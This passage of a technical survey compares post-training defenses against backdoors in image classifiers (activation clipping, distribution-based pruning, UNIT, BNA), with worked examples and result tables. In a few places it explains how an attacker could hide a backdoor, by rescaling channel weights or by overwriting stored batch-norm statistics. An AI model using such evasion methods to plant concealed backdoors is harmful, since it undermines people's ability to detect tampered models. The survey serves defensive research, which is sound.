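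After each step, the procedure checks accuracy on the clean set. If it is at least 95%, λ goes up by a fixed factor and the bounds shrink faster. Otherwise λ goes down by the same factor. The result should be the smallest set of bounds that met the accuracy requirement. (The printed algorithm compares the best bounds so far with the starting bounds, not with the current ones. Anyone who followed it literally would keep the bounds from the first successful step, which are still close to 100.)

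To see what the bounds were cutting off, Wang and colleagues also solved the problem with triggered images labeled as the target class. These second bounds show how high each channel's activation must be for the backdoor to work. In the first convolutional layer of a network with a BadNets backdoor, the backdoor needed much higher activations in some channels than the clean bounds allow.

MM-BM works with very few clean images but does better with more. Wang and colleagues tested it on eight groups of CIFAR-10 networks whose triggers were patches, blended patches or a change to a single pixel. After clipping, each group's average ASR was between 1.8% and 12.2% with 20 clean images per class, and between 1.2% and 2.4% with 500.

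### MMAC: limiting the largest margin

MM-BM pulls every bound down, whether or not the channel is involved in a backdoor. The main argument in *MM-BD*, however, is that a backdoor should let the target class win by an unusually large margin on some input. In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023) found it "somewhat surprising" that MM-BM doesn't use the margin. Their alternative, Maximum-Margin Activation Clipping (MMAC), keeps the logit error but penalizes the margins instead of the bounds.

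If Mₖ(x) is the margin of class k in the clipped network, MMAC minimizes

E(Z) + λ (1/K) Σₖ (1/J) Σⱼ Mₖ(xₖⱼ),

where xₖ₁ to xₖⱼ are J inputs on which class k has a very large margin. These inputs aren't in the clean set, so MMAC has to search for them. It alternates between two tasks:

- With the bounds fixed, it starts from images of random pixels and changes them step by step to increase the margin of a given class. It does this J times for every class. On CIFAR-10, J is 50, so it produces 500 images.
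- With those images fixed, it adjusts the bounds to reduce the objective. After several adjustments, it searches again, because clipping one high-margin input may leave others untouched.

The search starts from many random images because each run may end at a different peak, and Wang and colleagues want to lower all the peaks, not just the highest. They stop when the objective changes by less than 0.0001 between iterations, or after 300 iterations. As in MM-BM, λ rises and falls to keep accuracy on the clean set near a chosen minimum.

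In the example with one trigger channel, suppose that clean images never raise that channel above 3. A search for high truck margins finds an input that raises it to 10. Lowering the channel's bound from 10 to 3 reduces the truck margin on that input by 7 and changes no clean logit. Lowering the fur channel's bound from 2 to 1 would reduce the largest dog margin by only 1 and also lower the dog logit on clean pictures of dogs. Lowering the trigger channel's bound is therefore much more useful for MMAC. MMAC runs the same search for every class, so it doesn't require knowing that truck is the target class.

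Wang and colleagues start every bound at 1 in the experiments in *Improved Activation Clipping*. Many normal activations are probably higher than that, so the logit error first has to push some of the bounds up. However, an adjustment can move a bound only if some activation is above it. The attacker described earlier, who divides a channel's incoming weights by 20 and multiplies its outgoing weights by 20, could reduce the trigger's activation from 10 to 0.5. If nothing the search finds raises the channel above 1, its bound will stay at 1 and the backdoor will still work. Wang and colleagues also mention starting each bound at the largest activation that clean images produce in its channel. For a channel with a clean range of 0 to 2, the rescaled range would be 0 to 0.1, so the bound would start at 0.1 and clip the trigger.

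This searching makes MMAC slow. It took about 274 seconds to repair a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, compared with about 25 seconds for MM-BM. On a ResNet-32, it took 261 seconds, roughly a sixth of the time needed to train the network.

### The first-order argument for clipping

The appendix of *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation* gives a mathematical argument for MMAC. It treats the trigger v as a small addition to a clean dog picture x and estimates its effect from the gradients of the logits, that is, from the rates at which they change as each pixel changes. In the clipped network, the truck score minus the dog score is then

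ḡₜ(x + v) − ḡₛ(x + v) ≈ ḡₜ(x) − ḡₛ(x) + v·∇ḡₜ(x) − v·∇ḡₛ(x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, v·∇ḡₜ(x) can't be larger than the length of v times the length of the gradient. To this approximation, the difference is therefore at most

ḡₜ(x) − ḡₛ(x) + ‖v‖ ‖∇ḡₜ(x)‖ − v·∇ḡₛ(x).

If this upper limit is negative, the network still classifies the picture as a dog. (The printed version adds the dog logit where it should subtract it.) Suppose the dog logit is 5 higher than the truck logit on the clean picture, and the trigger has length 5 and lowers the dog logit by 1. If the truck gradient has length 3, the upper limit is −5 + 15 + 1 = 11, so the truck logit may end up higher. If clipping reduces the length of the gradient to 0.7, the limit is −5 + 3.5 + 1 = −0.5, so the dog logit stays higher.

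Wang and colleagues argue that, for a dog picture, clipping should leave the dog logit and its gradient about the same, because MMAC preserves the logits of clean images. They argue that the truck logit and its gradient may shrink, because a ReLU's output stops rising once it reaches its bound.

They say only that the reduction "may be significant enough", and there is reason to doubt that it explains much of clipping's effect. MMAC's logit error covers every class on every clean image. On dog pictures, it preserves the truck logit as well as the dog logit, so ḡₜ(x) shouldn't fall by much.

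The other, more serious problem is that the gradient is computed at the clean picture, where the trigger channel is usually well below its bound. Suppose the channel has a bound of 3 and an activation of 0.5 on a clean picture of a dog, which rises to 10 when the trigger is present. At 0.5 the bound has no effect, so the channel contributes the same gradient with and without clipping. Clipping stops the trigger only when the activation passes 3, and a first-order estimate at x doesn't capture that. The argument works only for channels that have already reached their bounds on the clean picture. There are probably some of these, since clipping lowers clean accuracy somewhat, but the simple example with scores of 10 and 6 explains the method better.

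### MMDF: comparing the two networks

Because clipping changes no weights, the defender can keep both versions of the network and compare their answers. The Maximum-Margin Defense Framework (MMDF) uses the comparison to find triggered images. If k is the class that the original network chooses for an image x, MMDF calculates

S(x) = margin of k in the original network − margin of k in the clipped network.

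The two margins should be similar on clean images. When an image contains a trigger, the original margin depends on activations that clipping removes, so S should be large.

To decide what counts as large, MMDF calculates S for every image in the clean set and fits a normal distribution to the results. It flags an image if the probability of getting a value of S at least as large as that image's is below 0.005 under this distribution. Suppose S averages 0.5 on clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The highest 0.5% of a normal distribution begins 2.576 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is 0.5 + 2.576 × 0.4, or about 1.53.

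In the single-channel example, truck leads dog by 4 in the original network and trails by 3 in the clipped one. The drop is 7, far above the threshold. The test can also detect a trigger when both networks give the same wrong answer. If the dog is hard to recognize and scores only 2.5, truck leads by 7.5 in the original network and by 0.5 in the clipped one, so the drop is again 7. In the example with five channels at 2.5, the bound of 3 has no effect, so the drop is 0 and MMDF doesn't flag the image.

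If MMDF doesn't flag an image, the user takes the original network's answer. This avoids most of the accuracy loss that clipping would otherwise cause. For a flagged image, the user can either refuse to classify it or take the clipped network's answer with the suspicious class k ruled out. In the hard-to-recognize dog picture, ruling out truck leaves dog as the best class.

Because MMDF rules out k, a false alarm on an image that the original network classified correctly always produces a wrong answer. On networks without a backdoor, MMDF lowered average accuracy from 91.41% to 88.99%, so it must have flagged at least 2.42% of the test images by mistake, almost five times the intended 0.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that the real rate may differ from the intended one because a small clean set gives only a rough estimate of the distribution.

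When S was plotted for 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images under each attack, the two groups were clearly separate for BadNets and the clean-label attack, both of which used a visible patch. The groups overlapped for the other attacks.

### Results with 50 clean images per class

Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 with 50 clean images per class, or 500 in total. The table in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation* lists 50 as the size of the whole clean set, but the text gives it as the number per class. The other defenses in Zheng and colleagues' tests of CLP also had 500 clean images.

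Each cell below gives the average ASR followed by the PACC, in percent.

| Attack | No defense | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41 / 0.57 | 1.49 / 86.53 | 2.21 / 83.57 | 0.09 / 86.01 |
| Blended patch | 95.08 / 4.67 | 3.45 / 86.92 | 4.00 / 85.18 | 1.24 / 86.92 |
| WaNet | 96.25 / 3.48 | 9.85 / 78.23 | 4.24 / 84.20 | 2.66 / 85.02 |
| Input-aware | 94.26 / 5.50 | 1.57 / 79.75 | 1.70 / 81.86 | 3.37 / 80.81 |
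| Clean-label | 94.13 / 5.72 | 1.79 / 85.79 | 1.74 / 85.76 | 0.01 / 86.81 |

For BadNets, about 134 of the 9,000 triggered images are still classified as the target class with MM-BM, 199 with MMAC and 8 with MMDF. Ordinary mistakes would put roughly 100 images in that class. MMDF can go below that level because it never gives a flagged image the class that the original network chose.

Most of these images also return to their true class, as measured by PACC. After MM-BM, the network correctly classifies 86.53% of images with the BadNets patch, compared with 89.12% of clean images. The gap is wider for the input-aware attack (79.75% against 86.08%) and wider still with MMDF (80.81% against 89.22%). Wang and colleagues suggest combining clipping with fine-tuning to recover more of these images.

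There is only limited evidence that MMAC works better than MM-BM, although its objective is more direct. Among the attacks in the table, MMAC has a clear advantage only on WaNet. MM-BM's ASR on WaNet averages 9.85% with a standard deviation of 11.33 points, so MM-BM must have worked much better on some networks than on others. Over the other four attacks, the average ASR is 2.1% for MM-BM and 2.4% for MMAC. MMAC also does better on the chessboard pattern, but it doesn't stop that attack reliably.

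Fine-pruning did much worse on BadNets, leaving an ASR of 86.49% even with ten times as many clean images. Wang and colleagues found channels with high activations on both clean and triggered images. Fine-pruning has to keep such a channel because it removes only inactive ones, whereas clipping can keep the channel's normal range and limit activations above it. I-BAU came closer to matching clipping. It looks for small changes to each image that cause mistakes, then trains the network to resist them. With 100 clean images per class, it reduced the BadNets ASR to 2.45%, but the clean-label attack still had an ASR of 35.59%.

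Limiting activations also reduces the accuracy of networks without a backdoor, and this loss matters because the defender doesn't know whether there was an attack. Average accuracy fell from 91.41% to 88.70% with MM-BM and to 87.47% with MMAC, or about 394 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images for MMAC. Much of the loss probably comes from the accuracy setting, because λ keeps rising until accuracy on the clean set falls to about 95%. MMAC's definition includes only clean images that the original network classifies correctly. If 5% of such images are then misclassified, overall accuracy falls from 91.41% to about 86.8%, close to the measured 87.47%. A higher accuracy setting would presumably preserve more accuracy, but it would also leave the bounds higher.

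MMAC was also effective on other datasets, using only five clean images per class. It reduced the BadNets ASR from 100% to 3.97% on CIFAR-100, from 96.95% to 1.71% on Tiny ImageNet, and from 100% to 0.11% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. In networks without a backdoor, it lowered accuracy by about one point or less on the first two datasets, but by almost five points on GTSRB.

A backdoor that works on only one source class can be harder to remove. When a blended patch made the network classify images of one CIFAR-10 class as another, the average ASR was 16.42% after MMAC and 9.22% after MMDF, compared with 4.00% and 1.24% when the patch worked on all nine source classes. With a BadNets patch, the number of source classes made little difference.

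The input-aware results also vary between experiments. In *MM-BD*, MM-BM reduced the ASR of this attack from 99.42% to 12.30%, while in the later experiment, clipping reduced it from 94.26% to 1.57%. Small differences between defenses in the table therefore mean little for this attack.

### Networks that also need lower bounds

An upper bound is enough for ReLU because its output can't go below zero. Some networks use LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. With a multiplier of 0.1, a pre-activation of −40 becomes an activation of −4. If the weight from this channel to the truck logit is −2, the activation adds 8 to the logit, and no upper bound on the channel can reduce that. A lower bound of −0.5 would cut the contribution to 1.

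Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with LeakyReLU on CIFAR-10 and gave it a BadNets backdoor. In the first convolutional layer, the trigger produced unusually large positive and negative activations. They used the MMAC objective to learn an upper and a lower bound for each channel. MMAC reduced the attack success rate from 99.98% to 4.77% and clean accuracy from 91.96% to 87.16%. MMDF reduced the attack success rate to 0.01% and clean accuracy to 90.07%.

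The PACC after MMAC was 75.73%, about eight points lower than in the ReLU networks, so recovery was less complete. The test shows that clipping in both directions works on this network. Wang and colleagues don't give a result for upper bounds alone, so it's unclear how much of the backdoor depended on negative values.

### Clipping without a separate clean set

A defender who trained the network may have the training data but no trusted images. *PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) therefore selects images that are probably clean from the poisoned training set. It measures how well the network's prediction for each image matches the label, using symmetric cross-entropy, which averages the usual training loss with a version in which the prediction and the label swap roles. It keeps the images with the lowest loss in each class, 2,500 in total, and uses them to learn bounds with the MM-BM objective.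 It then fine-tunes the network's last layer on the same images, partly by training the network to give the same answer when an image is flipped or its brightness changes.

The selection step is risky because a successful backdoor also gives poisoned images a low loss. At a poisoning rate of 10%, about half of the CIFAR-10 training images labeled with the target class carry the trigger. If many of these enter the selected set, the logit error will preserve the network's response to the trigger and keep the bounds high. Xu and colleagues don't report how many poisoned images they selected. As they enlarged the set, the ASR fell at first but then rose, and they attribute the rise to poisoned images.

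On CIFAR-10, the selected images reduced the ASR about as well as a real clean set, but neither worked well at a high poisoning rate. At 10%, the BadNets ASR was still 28.07% after MM-BM with trusted images and 28.13% after clipping with the selected ones. Fine-tuning the last layer after clipping lowered the ASR to 6.62%. Over three attacks and two poisoning rates, the average ASR was 18.65% after clipping alone and 8.07% after the full method, which includes fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues give no results for fine-tuning without clipping, so the bounds may contribute little to the improvement.

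Clipping worked much better on CIFAR-100, where every ASR after clipping was below 1%, but it also reduced clean accuracy more. For WaNet at a 10% poisoning rate, MM-BM reduced clean accuracy from 71.10% to 58.30%.

Xu, Gu and Sakurai, in *Efficient Activation Clipping for Backdoor Defense in Image Classification*, do without the optimization as well. They record the activations that the training data produce at each unit and set its bound to

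c = μ + λσ,

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and λ now sets how strict the bound is. This amounts to a limit on the unit's z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the mean. The abstract describes clipping during training, but the body presents the method as a repair for a network that has already been trained. They presented it at a Japanese security symposium in October 2024 as work in progress without peer review.

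With 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, they report an ASR of 1.1% for BadNets and 9.8% for both the blended attack and WaNet. With MM-BM, the ASRs were 1.1%, 11.7% and 10.1%. Their method's clean accuracy was 1.1 to 2.1 points higher than MM-BM's. They don't give the value of λ. They say in the abstract that their method is faster, but the paper contains no running times.

The poisoned images also raise the mean and standard deviation, which limits this rule in the same way as CLP's threshold. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on every clean image and 10 on every triggered one. With 1% of the images poisoned, the mean is 1.09 and the standard deviation is about 0.90, so λ = 3 gives a bound of about 3.8 and clips the triggered activations. With 10% poisoned, the mean is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 2.7, so the bound is exactly 10 and the triggered activations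 are unchanged. Xu and colleagues tested only the 1% rate.

MM-BM learns its bounds from clean images and doesn't have this problem, but it also did worse at higher poisoning rates in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Its ASR for BadNets was 1.1% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 11.33% at 5% and 28.07% at 10%. The 1% result comes from a separate paper with a slightly different network, so the poisoning rate may not be the only cause. Wang and colleagues found no such increase for the clean-label attack, where MM-BM's ASR stayed between 1.64% and 1.82% at every poisoning rate from 0.4% to 25%. Training on more triggered images might cause a network to detect the trigger with more channels, so that each channel's activation would need to rise less. Neither group measured whether this happens.

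## Comparing activation distributions with those of clean data

MM-BM and MMAC use clean images to learn how low each activation bound can go. The same images also show the usual distribution of a channel's values, so a defender can compare whole distributions as well as the highest values. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that in some channels of a backdoored network, clean and triggered images form two separate groups of values. In the other channels, the trigger makes almost no difference. The same four researchers introduced CLP, which uses weights to choose which channels to prune. The two defenses in this paper also prune channels, but choose them by how their values are distributed.

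### Two groups of values in one channel

Zheng and colleagues passed 1,000 CIFAR-10 images through a backdoored ResNet-18, with and without the trigger. For each image, they recorded the highest pre-activation in each channel's map. They used pre-activations because the ReLU removes negative values, which would distort the shape of the distribution. In a typical channel, the values formed a single bell curve that stayed in the same place when they added the trigger. In a channel that the backdoor depended on, the triggered images formed a second curve with a different center.

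They call a channel a backdoor neuron if its sensitivity is above a chosen threshold. A channel's sensitivity is the amount by which pruning it alone lowers the network's loss on triggered images, measured against their true classes.

Their methods rest on two assumptions. One is that the network has at least one backdoor neuron. The other is that each channel's pre-activations on the poisoned training set follow a mixture of two normal distributions,

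(1 − ρ) N(μ, σ²) + ρ N(μ̂, σ̂²),

where ρ is the poisoning rate, μ and σ² are the mean and variance on clean images, and μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance on triggered ones. In a backdoor neuron, μ and μ̂ are far apart. In every other channel, the two means are almost equal, and so are the two variances. Zheng and colleagues say that they base this on observation and that their methods work only when it holds.

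This is a strong assumption, because the channels that matter to the backdoor must also be the ones whose activations visibly split into two groups. If the trigger instead raises the activations of a hundred channels slightly, pruning any one of them will hardly change the loss, and none will show two groups.

### Entropy-based pruning

Entropy-based pruning (EP) is for a defender who has the poisoned training data but doesn't know which images are poisoned. The defender trains a network on all the data, which gives it the backdoor, and then looks for channels whose values split into two groups.

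EP measures the split with differential entropy, which describes how spread out a distribution with density p is:

h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz.

Entropy rises with variance, so EP first standardizes each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every channel then has variance 1, and only the shape of the distribution affects the entropy. Among all distributions with variance 1, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, ½ log(2πe), or about 1.42. A channel whose activations form a single bell curve should be close to this maximum, while one whose activations form two separate groups should be below it.

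Suppose a channel's values follow N(0,1) on clean images and N(6,1) on triggered ones, and the poisoning rate is 10%. The overall mean is 0.6. The overall variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 4.24, so the standard deviation is 2.06. Dividing the values by 2.06 leaves two narrow groups, each with a standard deviation of 0.49, and very few values between them. The entropy is then about 1.02. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it would be about 1.32, which is much closer to the value for a normal distribution. If the trigger raised the channel by only 1 at a poisoning rate of 10%, the two curves would overlap so much that the entropy would be less than 0.001 below the maximum.

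EP calculates the entropy of every channel and prunes those that are more than u standard deviations below the mean for their layer.

A channel can also have two groups of values without detecting the trigger. In CIFAR-10, trucks make up 10% of the clean images. If a late channel responds to wheels and has values around 6 on trucks and around 0 on everything else, its entropy is also about 1.02. EP can distinguish this channel from one that detects the trigger only by comparing it with the rest of the layer. Zheng and colleagues assume that ordinary channels are close to normal, which is less plausible in late layers, where channels respond to particular kinds of object.

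### Pruning based on the stored BN statistics

BN statistics-based pruning (BNP) needs only the network and a set of clean images. If the training data contained triggered images, batch normalization's stored mean and variance for each channel reflect both clean and triggered images. The defender can calculate the same statistics on clean images alone and see which channels differ.

BNP treats both distributions as normal and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If a channel has mean μ and standard deviation σ on the clean set, and the network has stored m and s, the divergence is

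log(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − ½.

In the example with groups at 0 and 6, the clean set gives μ = 0 and σ = 1, while the stored values are m = 0.6 and s = 2.06. The divergence is 0.722 + 1.36/8.48 − 0.5, or about 0.38. A channel that the trigger doesn't affect has a divergence of about zero. BNP prunes channels whose divergence is more than u standard deviations above their layer's mean. As with CLP, this rule can remove at most 10% of a layer's channels at u = 3.

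The wheel channel is not a problem for BNP if the clean set contains the usual share of trucks, because both sets of statistics then include trucks. If the clean set had no trucks, the wheel channel's divergence would be 0.38, the same as the trigger channel's.

The divergence depends on both the poisoning rate and the size of the shift. If the rate is 1% and the groups are still at 0 and 6, the divergence falls from 0.38 to about 0.02, because the rare triggered images hardly change the stored statistics. With a rate of 10% and a shift of 1, it is about 0.006.

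A small patch may also be harder to detect this way, because BN statistics average over every position in a map, while EP uses the highest value. If a map has 64 positions and the trigger raises four of them by 6, a 10% poisoning rate shifts only 0.6% of the recorded values, and the divergence is about 0.01.

An attacker who supplies the finished network can hide the difference by replacing the stored 0.6 and 2.06 with the clean values 0 and 1, dividing the learned scale by 2.06 and adjusting the learned offset to match. The layer still computes the same output for every image, but BNP finds a divergence of zero. Someone who only adds poisoned images to another person's training set can't do this.

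### Separation without extreme values

Neither EP nor BNP requires triggered values to be unusually high. If the trigger lowers the channel's activation from 0 to −6, the entropy is still 1.02 and the divergence is still 0.38. An upper bound on the activation would have no effect on this trigger, which works by suppressing the channel.

The triggered values can even lie within the normal range. If the trigger raises the channel's average from 0 to 2, about one clean image in 44 has a value above the triggered average, so a typical triggered value is hardly an outlier in magnitude. But at a 10% poisoning rate the divergence is 0.036, more than the 0.02 for a shift of 6 at a 1% rate. Whether BNP prunes the channel depends on how much the divergences in the rest of the layer vary.

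The success of EP or BNP therefore shows that a few channels respond differently to triggered images, but not that the backdoor needs activations outside the clean range.

### Results of EP and BNP

Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18 with a 10% poisoning rate. For BNP, they used 500 clean images and u = 3 on CIFAR-10, and 5,000 clean images and u = 4 on Tiny ImageNet. The attacks included Refool, which blends a second picture into the image to look like a reflection in a window.

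Each cell below gives ACC followed by ASR, in percent, for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | No defense | EP | BNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 93.86 / 100.00 | 93.88 / 0.86 | 93.60 / 1.60 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.60 / 93.89 | 94.49 / 0.61 | 94.25 / 0.72 |
| Clean-label | 94.99 / 98.83 | 94.42 / 0.91 | 94.14 / 7.03 |
| WaNet | 94.11 / 99.67 | 93.79 / 2.80 | 94.05 / 3.39 |
| Blended | 94.17 / 99.62 | 93.67 / 2.24 | 94.17 / 2.71 |
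| Refool | 94.24 / 98.40 | 93.35 / 8.90 | 93.69 / 6.48 |
| Input-aware | 93.87 / 97.91 | 93.17 / 0.94 | 93.15 / 0.64 |

The results for Tiny ImageNet are in the same format.

| Attack | No defense | EP | BNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 61.36 / 97.38 | 60.68 / 0.86 | 61.60 / 1.60 |
| Clean-label | 65.61 / 56.58 | 64.47 / 0.10 | 64.86 / 0.05 |
| WaNet | 61.47 / 99.98 | 60.53 / 0.02 | 61.58 / 0.01 |
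| Refool | 53.26 / 80.61 | 51.29 / 17.07 | 52.41 / 23.79 |
| Blended | 62.85 / 99.83 | 60.67 / 0.69 | 60.77 / 0.85 |
| Input-aware | 61.40 / 98.28 | 61.26 / 0.60 | 61.30 / 0.60 |
| Sample-specific | 66.51 / 99.78 | 64.20 / 0.11 | 64.64 / 0.01 |

Both methods remove most of these backdoors and lose little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR is 2.47% after EP and 3.22% after BNP. According to the paper's text, the ASR on CIFAR-10 is below 1%, but only six of the 14 figures in the table are that low. The BadNets ASRs are also identical on the two datasets, at 0.86% for EP and 1.60% for BNP. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone probably copied the figures from one table to the other.

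The clearest failure is against Refool, especially on Tiny ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Refool's clean and triggered values may be closer together than those of other attacks. ANP reduced Refool's ASR on Tiny ImageNet from 80.61% to 0.21%, with clean accuracy less than two points lower than BNP's, so the backdoor was not especially hard to remove. A baseline that prunes channels by the size of their activations did much worse than either EP or BNP.

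BNP's results differ most from CLP's on the input-aware attack. The undefended CIFAR-10 network has the same ACC and ASR as the one in the CLP experiments, so it is probably the same network. CLP left an ASR of 9.88%, compared with 0.64% for BNP. The channels this backdoor used seem to have had unusual distributions but not especially large weights. However, BNP had 500 clean images and CLP had none.

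BNP took 0.39 seconds, while EP took 10.69 seconds and the other methods in the comparison took at least 12.35. It only has to run the clean images through the network once and compare two pairs of numbers per channel.

Ten clean images were enough for BNP to repair networks backdoored by the BadNets, clean-label and blended attacks. With ten independent values, random error would produce a divergence of about 0.1 in a normal channel, well below the 0.38 in the example. Each image supplies a value at every position in the feature map, so the error should be smaller than that. More images made the results steadier but improved the average only for Refool, which clearly needed more than ten.

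### UNIT: a separate limit for each neuron

*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen et al., 2024) clips each neuron's activation to a range estimated from clean images. It uses clipping instead of pruning because some attacks hide the backdoor in neurons that the network also needs for clean images.

Cheng and colleagues first compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images in ResNet-18 networks backdoored by 11 attacks. They selected the 1% of neurons in each network's 12th layer that contributed most to classifying triggered images. The activations for the two sets of images were clearly separate in every backdoored network and overlapped in a clean one. Cheng and colleagues say that the triggered activations were much higher, but they plotted them after principal component analysis, which combines many neurons into a few new axes. The direction of such an axis is arbitrary, so the plots are better evidence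 of separation than of higher activations.

UNIT's procedure has four steps:

1. Split the clean set into four parts for adjusting the limits and one part for checking accuracy.
2. Set each neuron's starting limit to its mean clean activation plus four standard deviations.
3. Adjust all the limits to reduce the classification loss on clean images plus α times the sum of the limits. Repeat this 50 times.
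4. After each adjustment, check the accuracy. If it has fallen by no more than 2 percentage points, double α, which tightens the limits. Otherwise, halve α. Keep the lowest set of limits that met the accuracy requirement.

The procedure is similar to MM-BM but starts from each neuron's clean distribution rather than an arbitrary high value. It also covers every layer, and its loss uses the images' labels, whereas MM-BM is designed to preserve the original logits.

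Cheng and colleagues compared UNIT with a simpler rule that sets every limit the same number of standard deviations above the mean, as Xu and colleagues did with poisoned training data. They tested both on an attack called DFST, whose trigger makes the whole picture look sunlit. With limits at 3.5 standard deviations, clean accuracy was 90% but the ASR was still 20%. Limits at 1.5 standard deviations reduced the ASR to 4%, but accuracy fell to 40%. UNIT reached the same 4% with an accuracy of 91.6%, so adjusting each limit separately made a large difference.

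The adjustment may matter less for simpler attacks. In a test with the blended attack, ten steps at a learning rate of 0.001 reduced the ASR from 100% to 5.49%, and 50 steps reduced it to 4.91%. The optimizer, Adam, usually changes a limit by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so ten steps would change it by only about 0.01. Unless the activations are very small, the starting limits must have caused most of the drop in ASR.

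### UNIT's results on 14 attacks

The main experiments use ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, a 10% poisoning rate and 2,500 clean images, five times as many as BNP had.

| Attack | Trigger | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 94.82 → 92.48 | 100.00 → 0.78 |
| Trojan | Patch designed to activate chosen neurons | 94.73 → 92.38 | 100.00 → 2.17 |
| Clean-label | Patch on correctly labeled images | 94.58 → 92.21 | 98.46 → 1.09 |
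| Dynamic | Various generated patterns | 95.08 → 92.77 | 100.00 → 1.54 |
| Input-aware | Different pattern for each image | 91.15 → 89.93 | 97.96 → 1.03 |
| Refool | Reflection | 93.29 → 91.44 | 99.33 → 6.63 |
| SIG | Stripes on correctly labeled images | 94.97 → 92.48 | 99.80 → 1.74 |
| Blended | Faint noise over the image | 94.62 → 91.99 | 100.00 → 1.18 |
| WaNet | Slight bending | 94.36 → 91.02 | 99.80 → 2.44 |
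| Sample-specific | Invisible pattern for each image | 94.55 → 91.84 | 100.00 → 1.57 |
| LIRA | Learned faint changes to each image | 95.11 → 92.29 | 100.00 → 0.58 |
| Instagram | Photo filter | 94.62 → 91.43 | 99.59 → 4.98 |
| DFST | Sunlight effect | 93.25 → 91.64 | 99.77 → 4.02 |
| Adap-Blend | Blended pattern, with training that keeps triggered features close to clean ones | 94.22 → 90.84 | 82.80 → 15.03 |
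| Average | | 94.26 → 91.77 | 98.39 → 3.20 |

The best of the seven other defenses in this comparison left an average ASR of 8.08%. UNIT is not the best on every attack, but its highest ASR is 15.03%, while every other defense left an ASR of at least 24.19% on some attack. UNIT lowers clean accuracy by about 2.5 points on average, far more than EP or BNP does, and it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 without a backdoor by 2.83 points.

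Adap-Blend is the hardest attack for UNIT, as expected, because it is designed to keep clean and triggered features close together. It also requires the most clean data. UNIT left Adap-Blend's ASR at 47.64% with 500 clean images and 58.57% with 50. The average ASR over all 14 attacks rose much less, to 5.88% with 500 images and 8.41% with 50.

UNIT works equally well at different poisoning rates. For BadNets, it reduced the ASR to about 1% at every rate from 1% to 50%, and to 1.44% at 0.1%. This makes sense because UNIT doesn't use the stored BN statistics, in which a small number of poisoned images would be hard to notice.

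Limiting activations in only some layers shows that different backdoors rely on different parts of the network. With limits in just the first two layers, the attack success rate fell to 3.19% for BadNets but remained at 74.80% for Refool. With limits in just the last two layers, it fell to 7.95% for Refool but was 57.76% for Adap-Blend.

Cheng and colleagues also replaced ReLU with other activation functions in networks with a BadNets backdoor. With the sigmoid, which never outputs more than 1, the backdoor still had an ASR of 99.80%, and UNIT reduced it to 5.31%. The backdoor therefore did not need unlimited activations, although the trigger may still have produced values that were high for those units. Cheng and colleagues also applied UNIT to the attention layers of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, and reduced the BadNets ASR from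 100% to 5.78%.

In the supplement to *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues report much worse results for two newer clean-label attacks. UNIT reduced the ASR of NARCISSUS from 95.48% to 37.97% and that of COMBAT from 88.74% to 48.58%, while CLP reduced them to 84.64% and 50.93%. The researchers think these attacks change activations too subtly for UNIT to set a limit between the clean and triggered values.

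### Attacks designed to avoid UNIT

Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT against three attacks based on BadNets in which the attacker knows about the defense. In one, the attacker trains the model with a penalty on the squared difference between clean and triggered activations. The strongest penalty reduced this difference from 0.1108 to 0.0015, but UNIT still lowered the ASR from 100% to 0.90%. They conclude that UNIT can clip triggered activations that are only slightly higher than clean ones.

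Another possible explanation is that training rescaled the network, as an attacker could do to hide a channel from CLP. Dividing every activation by 8.6 would produce the 74-fold reduction in squared difference seen here, but leave the triggered values just as unusual relative to the clean ones. Cheng and colleagues don't report the difference in standard deviations of the clean values, which would show whether the penalty brought the two groups closer together or only rescaled them.

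In another test, the trigger worked on only one source class, so the network had to combine it with that class's normal features. UNIT reduced the ASR from about 98% to between 0% and 4.40%, depending on the pair of classes. The last test used a yellow flower as the trigger and trained the network to ignore noisy versions of it, which might force the network to use neurons that recognize ordinary objects. The ASR after UNIT was about 1%. All three results are good, but a visible patch is one of the easiest triggers for UNIT, and the tests don't include a similar modification of a harder attack such as NARCISSUS.

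### Moving triggered activations back to the clean distribution

A limit leaves a triggered activation at the top of its allowed range. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) instead moves it back to where it would have been without the trigger. In the example with groups at 0 and 6, a limit of 2 changes a triggered value of 6.5 to 2, while subtracting 6 changes it to 0.5, an ordinary value for a clean image.

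The correction requires an estimate of the trigger, so the method, called Batch Normalization Alteration (BNA), starts with a detector such as Neural Cleanse. For each pair of classes, the detector searches for the smallest change that makes the network classify clean images of one class as the other. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor and gives an estimate of the target class and the trigger. If the detector finds no backdoor, BNA leaves the network unchanged, so a correctly identified clean network loses no accuracy.

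If it does find a backdoor, the defender adds the estimated trigger to clean images from the source classes. BNA then compares the distributions of each channel's activations with and without the trigger, and adjusts the BN means and standard deviations to make the two match. In general, it replaces an activation z with

max{min{(z − μ)/σ, ω}, ν},

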